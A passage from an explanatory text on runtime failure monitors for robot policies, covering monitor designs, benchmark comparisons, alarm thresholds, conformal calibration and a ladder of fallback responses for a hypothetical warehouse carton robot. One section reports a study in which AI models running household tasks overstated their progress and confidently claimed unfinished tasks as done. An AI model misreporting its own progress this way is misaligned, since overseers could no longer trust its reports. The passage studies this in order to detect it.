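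*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that measures unfamiliarity in another way. A network with fixed random weights turns the policy's image features into a list of arbitrary numbers, and a second network is trained to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. The second network reproduces them accurately for observations like those it was trained on and poorly for others, so the gap between the two outputs indicates how unfamiliar an observation is. FIPER adds up the gaps over a short period, because a policy can often handle one unfamiliar image but not many in a row.

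A learned policy, like an image classifier, can still succeed on unfamiliar input. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had two simulated robots close boxes whose sizes differed from those in training. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that compared image features with familiar ones flagged every failure, but also every success.

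### Plans that change too much

The monitor that Agia and colleagues proposed in the same paper, Sentinel, became a starting point for much of the later work. One half of it, called STAC, checks whether the policy's plans are consistent over time. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, called an *action chunk*, carry out the first part and then plan again. Suppose the carton robot plans 16 movements, makes eight and plans another 16. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, so a monitor can compare them:

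1. Each time the policy plans, the monitor has it generate a large batch of possible chunks instead of one.
2. After the robot has carried out part of a chunk and planned again, the monitor takes the overlapping movements from the old and new batches.
3. It calculates a statistical distance between the two batches, which is small if both contain the same mix of movements.
4. It adds up these distances from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

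Comparing batches matters because a policy may have several good options. If the robot can pass a pillar on either side, one randomly chosen chunk may go left and the next right without anything being wrong. But if most chunks in the old batch go left and most in the new batch go right, the plan has changed, and a robot whose plan keeps changing this way may hit the pillar.

In the box-closing task, STAC classified 96% of runs correctly across familiar and unfamiliar boxes. It did much worse when the policy was consistently wrong, detecting only 44% of failures in tests where the robots mostly stalled or drifted away from the task. If the carton robot pushed steadily against a jammed carton, its plans would hardly change, so STAC could miss the failure.

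The second half of FIPER also looks at planned movements, but it measures how scattered they are at a single moment. Suppose the carton robot's policy generates eight possible grasps. If four are 10 cm to the left of the carton's centre and four are 10 cm to the right, the policy has two clear options. If the eight are evenly spaced between those points, it has no clear plan. The usual measure of spread, the variance, gets these cases the wrong way round, with 100 cm² for the two clear options and about 43 cm² for the scattered grasps. Römer and colleagues therefore use *entropy*, which they calculate by sorting the movements into bins:

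E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of movements in bin i. Two equally full bins give an entropy of 0.69, and eight bins with one grasp each give 2.08. FIPER sums the entropy over all movements in the chunk and over a short period.

FIPER raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the planned movements are scattered. The carton robot could therefore carry on with a carton in a new colour as long as its planned movements were consistent. But FIPER misses a failure if the planned movements are consistent and wrong.

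### Inside the policy's network

As a VLA processes an image and an instruction, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Gu and colleagues plotted a VLA's activations during ten simulated tasks and found that those from failing runs clustered in one region, which they call the failure zone, even when the tasks differed. In one run, the activations stayed outside the zone until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

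The SAFE monitor is a small network that takes the activations from the VLA's last layer and estimates how likely the run is to fail. It learns from successful and failed runs of several tasks. In simulations with four combinations of VLA and benchmark, the simpler of its two versions had an average AUROC of 0.81 on new runs of the training tasks and 0.78 on tasks left out of training, where the best alternative reached 0.74.

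SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a carrot correctly but fails to place it in a bowl. SAFE would learn to treat the good grasp as a sign of failure. The paper's method instead trains the network to give failed runs a higher peak score than successful ones. It also finds the sharpest rise in the score during each failed run and trains the network to give higher scores after that point than before it. The method improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7% over the best earlier monitor of this type, without requiring anyone to mark when each failure began.

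Both methods still need recordings of failures. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid this by using the activations to estimate how much of the task remains. They label each moment of a successful demonstration with the share of its duration still to come, so the label falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They then fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts this label:

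ζ̂ = wᵀz + b

Here z is the list of activations, and w and b are the weights and constant found by linear regression. During a run, the monitor compares the estimate with the share that would remain at the same moment of an average successful run:

s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ)

where t is the time elapsed and μ the average length of a successful run. Suppose the carton robot's picks take 20 seconds on average. After 10 seconds, half of the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.8, the score is 0.3, which means that the robot is well behind. A robot that is ahead gets a negative score and never sets off an alarm.

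Training on robot movements seems to make this information easier to find. A probe on the VLA explained 83% of the variation in progress during successful simulated runs, compared with 69% for a probe on the vision-language model that the VLA was built on, which had never learned to control a robot.

### Where the next movement will lead

The monitors described so far rely on evidence that already exists. Suppose the carton robot has gripped a carton whose corner is caught behind the shelf's edge. The image looks normal until the arm starts to swing, and by then the carton may already be tearing. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to predict such failures before the robot moves.

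ReAP is trained in two stages. In the first, a detector learns to condense a camera image into a short list of numbers and convert that list into a risk between 0 and 1. The target risk stays at 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one. Like the method of Park and colleagues, this avoids treating the good early part of a failed run as bad. In the second stage, a predictor learns to estimate, from the current list and the policy's planned movements, what the list will be after the robot has made those movements. The detector converts this predicted list into a future risk. ReAP raises an alarm if either the present or the future risk is too high.

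Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor used the planned movements. When they replaced the plan with one from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. When they retrained it without information about the plan, it reached only 60–63%.

### A second model that watches

To detect the stalls that its consistency test misses, Sentinel uses a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. The VLM receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It reasons about the robot's progress and answers "ok" or "failure". When Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a single image instead of video, it judged every box-closing run a failure, including the successful ones. With video, it detected 77% of the failures and passed 91% of the successes.

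GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is most of a 20-second pick. Agia and colleagues accepted this delay because a stalled robot is usually less urgent than an erratic one. In the tests with mostly stalled robots, adding the VLM raised the detection rate from 44% to 93% and the false-alarm rate by 7%. They also tested the detectors on a real robot pushing a chair, using ten successful and ten failed runs. STAC detected eight of the failures, the VLM detected nine, and the two together detected all ten, with one false alarm.

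Sentinel raises an alarm if either half detects a problem, whereas FIPER requires both. Suppose two monitors each detect 80% of failures and raise false alarms in 10% of sound runs, and their mistakes are independent. If either can raise the alarm, they detect 96% of failures but stop 19% of sound runs. If both must agree, they detect 64% and stop only 1%. On the carton robot's 980 sound picks, that is 186 needless stops compared with about ten. A robot working near people might need to stop when either monitor raises an alarm for some dangers, while a robot sorting cheap goods could wait for both to agree.

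Later systems train the outside model on robot videos instead of using a general one. Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter VLM released in 2026, was trained to estimate progress using successful and failed runs of many robots. It takes about half a second per judgement. Ajith and colleagues compared it with RoboMonitor, the camera-based monitor they tested on reel packing. When both were trained on the same 52 labelled recordings, Robometer detected failures with an average precision of 59%, well ahead of RoboMonitor. With 100 recordings, Robometer reached 68% but fell slightly behind. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which was given only a few labelled examples in its instructions, reached 33%.

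An outside model needs no access to the policy, so the carton robot's owner could add one even if the company that sold the policy kept its internal workings secret.

### Comparing the monitors

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran most of these monitors on the same VLA, π0.5. They collected 600 simulated runs of six tasks, and half of the runs were failures. To see how the monitors handled unseen tasks, they trained each one on three of the tasks and tested it on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. They tested FAIL-Detect in two forms, one using images and the other using the VLA's activations.

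| Monitor | Signal | Trained on failures? | AUROC, all tasks in training | AUROC, unseen tasks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, first form | Images | No | 0.88 | 0.67 | 7.3 ms |
| FIPER, novelty half | Images | No | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.25 ms |
| FIPER, entropy half | Planned movements | No | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.1 ms |
| STAC | Planned movements | No | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 ms |
| FAIL-Detect, second form | Activations | No | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.17 ms |
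| SAFE, simpler version | Activations | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.12 ms |
| Progress probe | Activations | No | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.026 ms |
| Robometer, as released | Images | Yes | 0.78 | Not tested | 550 ms |
| Robometer, trained further | Images | Yes | 0.92 | Not tested | 550 ms |

The monitors that measure novelty did well when their training included all six tasks, but their scores fell sharply on unseen tasks. FAIL-Detect's score fell even though it uses activations, so the cause is probably the reliance on novelty rather than on images. In a new task, even successful runs are somewhat unfamiliar. The progress probe and SAFE kept almost all of their accuracy on unseen tasks. The drop matters less for a robot that repeats one task, but the carton robot's owner would need to retrain a novelty monitor whenever the policy took on a new job.

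An AUROC of 0.91 still leaves many failures undetected at a practical threshold. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the progress probe detected none of the failures in the first quarter of the run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. The more complex version of SAFE detected 11%, 37% and 72% at the same points. At the probe's rates, the carton robot would detect about 13 of its 20 failed picks in a shift and make 49 needless stops.

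Some failures had probably not begun in the first quarter of the task, but the probe's formula also makes failures hard to detect early. Five seconds into a 20-second pick, a robot that has made no progress is only a quarter of the task behind schedule. The probe therefore cannot replace the fast checks for people, collisions and overweight cartons.

The times in the table cover only the monitor's calculation. STAC takes 0.4 ms to compare two batches of plans, but generating the batches takes much longer. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC with 256 plans in each batch, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score. They left STAC out of their real-robot tests because it was too slow. SAFE and the progress probe need no extra plans because they use activations the VLA has already computed.

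STAC worked well in its original tests, but its performance may depend on the policy being monitored. On unseen tasks in one simulated benchmark, Gu and colleagues found that STAC had an AUROC of 0.85 with one VLA but 0.48 with another, which is no better than guessing. A robot builder should therefore test a monitor with the exact policy it will be used with.

### Results on real robots

Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the monitors on 120 runs of a real robot arm, with 20 runs of each of six tasks. Here they measured whether the monitor gave higher scores to moments after a failure had begun than to other moments. By this stricter measure, the probe's AUROC in simulation had been 0.79. On the real arm it ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans:

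| Monitor | Stack blocks | Put knife in bowl | Take spoon from stack | Move candy bag | Move coffee bag | Pour coffee beans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| FAIL-Detect, activations | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| FIPER, novelty half | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
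| Robometer, trained further | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

No monitor was best at everything. Some monitors' printed averages do not match their scores on the individual tasks, so the individual scores are a better guide, though they are uncertain because each comes from only 20 runs. The probe's AUROC for pouring beans was 0.84 when its training excluded that task, and it is hard to see why less relevant training would help so much.

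Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that bean spills are hard to detect because they can happen by chance during a normal movement and take up only a small part of the image, so the VLA's activations may hardly change. The carton robot could miss a small tear in the base of a carton for the same reason, at least until the contents fell out.

### A second comparison

Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with eight other monitors, but not with the progress probe. They used four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, and averaged the results over target false-alarm rates from 5% to 25%. ReAP came first in all four on a score that rewards early detection and penalises false alarms. Its average balanced accuracy was 80%. In failed runs, its first alarm came on average 41% of the way through, counting a missed failure as 100%.

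FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP in three of the four settings, though by only 0.1 percentage points in one of them, and its alarms came later in all three. With the VLA OpenVLA, FIPER reached 81% against ReAP's 77%, but its average alarm came 81% of the way through a failed run, compared with 33% for ReAP. FIPER's extra accuracy might be worth the later alarm if the carton robot only needed to set failed cartons aside for a person, but the robot would need the earlier alarm to stop a carton from falling.

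The ranking of the other monitors changed with the policy. On the same ten tasks, the more complex version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 87% with one VLA and 53% with OpenVLA. Gu and colleagues had also found lower scores with OpenVLA, but the difference was smaller.

On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. SAFE's simpler version reached 69%, 89% and 68%. The robot recorded the alarms but did not act on them, so these results do not measure the effect of stopping or recovering.

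ReAP's detector took 9.7 ms per check, and its predictor added about 14 ms to the policy's own 67 ms. FIPER and STAC each took about 224 ms, including the policy's own calculations and the extra plans. At 1 m/s, the carton robot's gripper travels 22 cm in that time. All of these times come from a powerful data-centre processor, so a small computer on board a robot would probably be slower.

### Asking the model how it is doing

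Some robots use a general-purpose model to choose each action from the instruction and camera images. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can report when something has gone wrong, by having eight models each carry out 100 household tasks in a simulator. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but not the strongest models available in late 2026.

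At each step, the model received an image and a written description of its own state and the visible objects. It reported which task requirements it had met and whether its last action had made progress, and predicted which requirements it would have met by the end. It also gave its confidence in each answer. The researchers compared the answers with the true state of the simulator.

Disturbances were introduced in about half of the runs. For example, the simulated body might drop an object, stop before reaching its destination or fail to open a door. The simulator did not report these events, but the next image and description usually showed them.

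The models' forecasts of the final result improved as a run went on, but their estimates of current progress got worse. Late in the runs, all eight models overstated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that early reports are easier because nothing is finished yet, whereas later the model has to check which actions worked and whether earlier achievements still hold.

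The models often failed to notice when they had lost progress. In one run, a disturbance made the body drop the bread it was supposed to eat. Because the hand was empty, the model reported that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor and the body's hunger level had not changed. In another run, a model correctly reported picking up a mop, then dropped it and reported that nothing had changed, with 99% confidence both times.

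Models also reported progress when nothing had changed. One ate an aubergine instead of the bread and counted the meal as done. When a model falsely reported progress and revised its forecast at the same step, its predicted completion rose by 30.6 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

The models were overconfident overall, but their confidence still gave some indication of which answers were correct. For reports of current progress, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.63 with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.93 with GPT-6.1 Terra. For reports on whether the last action had helped, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.83. A person could use the better models' confidence to decide which reports to check first, but a confident report of success from a weaker model would mean little.

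These results apply to any robot that uses a general model to decide when a job is finished. They don't directly apply to VLAs, because the models chose high-level actions such as "pick up the cup" and the simulator computed the movements. If such a model controlled the carton robot, it might report a delivery after the carton had torn and spilled its contents in the aisle. A scale under the conveyor could detect the error without using the model's report.

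## Setting the alarm threshold

Most of the monitors described so far raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold that someone has to choose. AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all possible thresholds, but the robot uses only one, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

The progress probe detects 64% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successful picks. In a shift of 1,000 picks with 20 failures, it would raise about 13 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about one in five alarms would be real.

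The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The low share of real alarms comes mostly from b, which is only 2% here. To make half of the alarms real at the same detection rate, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 1.3%.

Test results can look much better because test sets usually contain many failures. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate that when a monitor detects 35% of failures in time and raises false alarms in 20% of successful runs, at least 71% of its alarms are real. But the robot failed in 58% of their simulated runs. At the carton robot's failure rate, 3.4% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

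Some users expect far fewer false alarms than any of these monitors can achieve. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on industrial plants, cites the view that one false alarm in six months can be too many. That rate is about one false alarm per million checks, roughly a thousandth of the lowest rate the paper's own monitor could reach.

### How false alarms add up

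A 1% false-alarm rate per check is very different from 1% per pick. Suppose a monitor checks a 20-second pick 30 times, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

and the robot would interrupt about 255 of its 980 sound picks. Successive checks usually resemble each other, which lowers the figure, but it can stay high. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) tested a monitor that watches 20 connections over 151 overlapping periods. Its limit should have given a false alarm in about 1% of individual tests, yet 90% of the runs in which nothing changed set off an alarm. A higher limit and a longer required series of high readings cut this to 10%, but the strictest rule missed 18 of 40 real changes.

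Waiting for several high readings in a row is called *persistence*. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes it as a firing delay, which engineers have to choose together with the threshold. Requiring two high readings in a row lowers the carton robot's chance of a false alarm per pick from 26% to about 0.3%, again assuming independence. The second reading comes 0.67 seconds after the first, during which the gripper can travel 67 cm.

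In practice, persistence removes fewer false alarms than this because a loose sensor or a reflection can spoil many readings in a row. According to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a delay of 14 seconds halved the false alarms in an intensive care unit, and 19 seconds removed two-thirds of them. A robot can wait that long to report a stalled task, but not to react to a person near its arm.

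Engineers can also set the limit to control false alarms per pick rather than per check. They record the highest score in each of many successful picks and choose a limit that few of these peaks exceed. This adds no fixed waiting time, but the limit has to be higher, so a slowly rising score takes longer to reach it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* also smooths the score over 50 readings before taking the peak, which removes brief spikes but delays the response to real changes.

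A score that hovers around its limit can switch an alarm on and off repeatedly. *Hysteresis* prevents this by using separate limits for entering and leaving the alarm state. In *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical plants, a high alarm starts when a measurement reaches L and clears only when it falls below L − h. The carton robot might slow down when a person comes within 2 m and speed up again only when the person is more than 2.3 m away. Hysteresis doesn't delay the start of the alarm, but it keeps the robot slow for longer.

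### Calibrating the limit from successful runs

*Conformal calibration* gives a limit for the whole pick without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. It needs successful runs that the engineers did not use to train the monitor:

1. Collect N successful runs and record the highest score in each.
2. Sort these N scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm in a successful run.
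4. Calculate k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Use the kth score in the sorted list as the limit, and raise an alarm when a new run exceeds it.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the limit is the 95th score. If the robot makes one more successful pick under the same conditions, that pick's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in places 96 to 100, which has a 5% chance of happening.

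This argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the same runs is equally likely. It makes no assumption about how the monitor computes its score.

A 5% bound needs at least 19 successful runs, and a 1% bound needs 99. For the 5% bound, k is 19 with 19 runs, so the limit is the highest score. With 18 runs, k still rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th score. Even a limit at the highest score would leave a 1 in 19 chance, or 5.3%, that the next successful run exceeds it. In tests on a real arm, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration, so they could not set a limit for any rate below about 7%.

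*VLA-FAIL* (2026) used 20 runs, barely enough for a 5% bound, so the limit is again the highest score. One unusual run can then raise the limit so far that the monitor misses many failures, and the paper reports low detection rates on some tasks for this reason.

Some researchers leave out the "+1" and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the runs' scores. With 20 runs, that is the 19th-lowest score, and the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses this simpler rule, so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

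The 5% bound is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 runs, about one set in ten gives a limit whose true false-alarm rate is above 8%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter bound that holds with a chosen probability for the particular set collected, if the runs are independent. To be 90% sure of a rate below 5%, the carton robot's engineers would have to use the 98th score as the limit instead of the 95th.

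### Limits that change during a run

Many scores rise and fall even when everything goes well. If the carton robot's score is usually low while the arm reaches for a carton and higher while it grips, a constant limit has to allow for the grip and may miss trouble during the reach. Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* therefore use *time-varying bands*. *Foresight* (2026) gives the formula

limit at time t = μₜ + qσₜ

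where μₜ is the average score of successful runs at time t and σₜ measures how much their scores usually vary. For each calibration run, the engineers find the largest value of (score − μₜ)/σₜ at any moment, and they choose q by ranking these values.

Suppose q is 3. During the reach, the score averages 0.2 and σ is 0.05, so the limit is 0.35. During the grip, the average is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, so the limit is 0.8. A score of 0.6 sets off an alarm during the reach but not during the grip.

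Because q comes from the largest deviation in each run, the band controls false alarms over the whole run. With a separate 5% limit for each moment, false alarms would add up over the run. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches using ReAP's detector on the OpenVLA policy. The whole-run band had a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 62% for the separate limits. The separate limits raised alarms earlier, on average 15% of the way through a failed run instead of 45%.

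Time-varying bands work best when all runs keep roughly the same pace. If the carton robot waits ten seconds for someone to leave the aisle, it may apply the limit for gripping while the arm is still reaching. *VLA-FAIL* uses a constant limit because its runs vary in length, and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses one because new conditions can change the robot's speed. The carton robot might do better with a separate limit for each stage of its program, however long that stage takes.

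### Missed failures and unfamiliar conditions

Conformal calibration uses only successful runs, so it cannot bound the share of failures that the monitor misses. A monitor that scored runs at random would satisfy the 5% bound on false alarms, but it would detect only about 5% of failures.

Podolinsky and colleagues include failed runs in the calibration, which lets them bound both kinds of error with a method called *Learn-then-Test*. The software counts the false alarms and the late or missed detections at each of 181 thresholds. It accepts a threshold only if the counts are low enough to show, with 90% confidence overall, that both error rates meet their targets. If no threshold passes, the engineers learn before deployment that the monitor can't support those targets.

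The researchers tested the method on 14 splits of their simulated data, each with 66 to 90 successful and 92 to 120 failed runs for calibration. They required false alarms in at most 20% of successful runs and timely detection of at least 35% of failures, and the method found a threshold in seven of the splits. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the method failed in half of the splits to guarantee detection of even 10% of failures.

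The carton robot would need about five shifts to record 100 failures, and someone would have to mark when each one began. Podolinsky and colleagues used a Gemini model to mark the start times from video, for about one cent per failure.

They also tested how the two methods coped with new tasks, using the same 20% target for false alarms:

| Method | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Timely detection, familiar tasks | Timely detection, new tasks |
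|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal calibration, 14 splits | 19.2% | 37.2% | 72.9% | 61.8% |
| Learn-then-Test, 7 splits with a threshold | 10.4% | 15.5% | 58.1% | 37.0% |

Conformal calibration kept false alarms within the target on average on familiar tasks, but raised almost twice as many as the target allowed on new ones. Learn-then-Test stayed within the target on average, largely because its thresholds were stricter, but it detected far fewer failures in time.

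Conditions can also shift while the task stays the same. *Foundational World Models* lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot. Changing how the robot responds can also shift conditions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction* warns that new safety margins alter how robots behave and can invalidate the guarantee. If the carton robot starts slowing down after every alarm, its later picks may no longer resemble the calibration runs.

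### Recalibrating for new conditions

Engineers can prepare for some changes by including them in the calibration runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the SAFE monitor's training and calibration data. On a real arm running the policy π0-FAST, the monitor's F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.81. F1 combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

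With another policy, π0, it rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that flagged every run as a failure would have scored 0.73 because so many runs failed. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still do poorly on changes that the added runs don't include.

If the engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can give some calibration runs more weight, as *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) does. Suppose a tenth of the carton robot's calibration picks were in dim light, but now half of its picks are. The engineers would then give each dim calibration pick more weight when they rank the scores.

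If the engineers know only how large the change could be, they can add a safety margin, though in a warehouse they usually have to guess that size. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a change of size ρ adds at most ρ to the error rate, where ρ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. If ρ is 3%, a 5% bound becomes 8%. To keep the bound at 5%, they would have to calibrate for 2%, which takes at least 49 successful runs.

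The robot can also test whether its calibration still holds. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software for *conformal martingales*, which work like a series of bets that conditions have changed. After each successful run, the software calculates p, the share of all runs so far, including the new one, that scored at least as high. If conditions are unchanged, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The software starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each run by a factor such as

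0.5 / √p

A p of 0.04 multiplies the stake by 2.5, and a p of 0.64 multiplies it by about 0.63. If conditions have not changed, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If every new pick scores in the top 4%, the stake passes 20 after four picks, and the engineers should recalibrate or retrain the monitor.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) tried a related test on three sizes of drift, using 20 series of 500 readings from a robot for each size. The test detected the largest drift in nine of the 20 series, typically after about 143 readings. It detected the middle size in three series and the smallest in none.

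The limit can also adapt while the robot works. The robot in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) switches to an adaptive limit when its prediction errors no longer match the calibration data. This works for predicting where obstacles will move, because the robot soon observes where they went. A failure monitor gets less feedback, because when the robot stops a pick, nobody learns whether it would have failed. An adaptive limit can also hide a fault. If dirt slowly builds up on the carton robot's camera and the limit rises along with the scores, the robot may never report the dirt.

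### Joining several monitors

The previous section compared a robot that stops when either of two monitors raises an alarm with one that stops only when both do. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, the combined detection rates are

either: 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)  both: d₁d₂

and the same formulas apply to false alarms. Without independence, the false-alarm rate of "either" can be as high as the sum of the two rates, and that of "both" can be as high as the smaller one.

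Liu and colleagues counted the alarms of ReAP's two parts, the detector and the predictor, over 150 runs of each of two policies. They had set each part's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 15%:

| Alarm rule | OpenVLA: failures detected (of 75) | OpenVLA: false alarms (of 75) | π0: failures detected (of 60) | π0: false alarms (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45 | 14 | 47 | 2 |
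| Predictor alone | 58 | 13 | 42 | 2 |
| Either | 62 | 21 | 51 | 3 |
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |

With π0, the "either" rule is clearly better, since it detects 13 more failures than "both" and raises two more false alarms. With OpenVLA, it detects 21 more failures but raises 15 more false alarms. Both parts raised a false alarm in six of the successful OpenVLA runs, compared with the two or three expected if their mistakes were independent. The two parts share the same image features, which may be why they sometimes make the same mistake.

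Requiring both alarms also means waiting for the slower one. In the failed OpenVLA runs, detection came on average 53% of the way through when both alarms were required, compared with 33% when either was enough. These averages count missed failures as 100%.

False alarms add up as monitors are added. If the carton robot had eight monitors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and stopped for any of them, it might interrupt up to 40% of its good picks. To keep the total at 5%, the engineers could limit each monitor to a 0.625% false-alarm rate, but conformal calibration would then need at least 159 successful runs. They could also give a larger share of the 5% to the monitors that protect people.

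### When a stop is worth its cost

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what a stop costs and what it prevents. If a stop always prevents the failure, the robot should stop when

p × cost of failure > cost of stopping

where p is the probability that the pick will fail. Suppose a dropped carton costs 60 minutes of staff time and a stop costs 3. The robot should then stop whenever p is above 3/60, or 5%.

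By this rule, the monitor with one real alarm in five is well worth using. Its 13 real alarms save 780 minutes a shift, and all 62 stops take 186 minutes. If a failure caused only 10 minutes of delay, the limit would be 30%, and the monitor would waste more time than it saved. The limit also rises if stopping doesn't always help, from 5% to 10% if a stop prevents only half of the failures.

Most monitors' scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean the pick has an 80% chance of failing. The engineers can estimate p as the fraction of past picks with similar scores that failed. They need to use picks from normal work, because a test set with many failures would make the estimate too high.

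*RESCUE* (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to monitors for two VLAs. It calculated the highest false-alarm rate at which acting on the alarms would be worthwhile, based on how often the robot failed, how long its runs lasted and when the alarms came. The break-even rates were 1.01% and 0.45%. The monitors' nominal false-alarm rate was 5%, but their actual rates were 7.25% and 7.04%, so acting on their alarms did more harm than good, even for the VLA whose monitor detected 88% of the failures. The carton robot's break-even rate is about 25%, because its failures are so much worse than its stops.

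Engineers cannot rely on the cost rule alone where the robot might hurt someone. They would have to express an injury in minutes of lost work, and any finite figure would make some risk of injury acceptable to avoid a three-minute stop. The person in the aisle would bear that risk to save the warehouse time. The probability of injury is also hard to estimate because injuries are rare, and the most dangerous conditions may be missing from the records.

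Fixed limits on distance, speed and force must therefore take priority, and the robot can use the cost rule for decisions that affect only goods and time. But even when the robot must respond regardless of lost goods or time, stopping immediately may not be the safest response. If the arm stops above someone's feet while holding the carton with the wet base, the base can still tear and drop the contents on them.

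## Choosing between slowing down, falling back and stopping

Stopping immediately is not always safe, as with the wet carton, so a robot needs several possible responses and a quick way to choose among them.

### The ladder of responses

From the mildest to the most drastic, the carton robot can:

1. widen its safety margins and slow down, say from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s
2. look again, by repeating a measurement or moving the camera
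3. switch to another sensor or method, such as the lidar instead of a camera
4. drop part of the task, for example by skipping this carton or refusing all cartons over 3 kg
5. retreat to a safe pose, with the arm folded over its own base and the load held low
6. stop and hold its position with the motors on
7. stop and remove power from the motors.

The robot should choose the mildest of these responses that it can complete in time and that would still protect people if the alarm were real. It does not have to try them in order. Slowing down is useful alongside most of the others because it leaves more time for them.

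Some designers put stopping first. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot that checks several possible movements and rejects any that break fixed rules on geometry and motion. If it rejects them all, it brakes. Its next options are to reverse to the last position where it had an acceptable movement, search more widely for a new plan, and ask a person to take over. This order suits a robot that is safe at rest. Zhong and colleagues also want builders to report how often the robot uses each response, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful.

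### A fallback must not rely on what has failed

If the camera images have frozen, the robot can't look again with the same camera or use it to find a safe place for the carton. In general, a fallback must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. This rule removes different rungs of the ladder for each of the carton robot's eight assumptions:

| Failed assumption | The response must not rely on | What remains |
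|---|---|---|
| Nobody is near the moving arm | Free space around the arm | Slow down and stop; retreat only away from the person; remove power only if the arm cannot sag |
| The carton is not too heavy | Normal braking times | Slow down, then lower the carton onto the shelf below it |
| The gripper holds one carton | The recorded size of the load | Lower the load straight down, without swinging or folding the arm |
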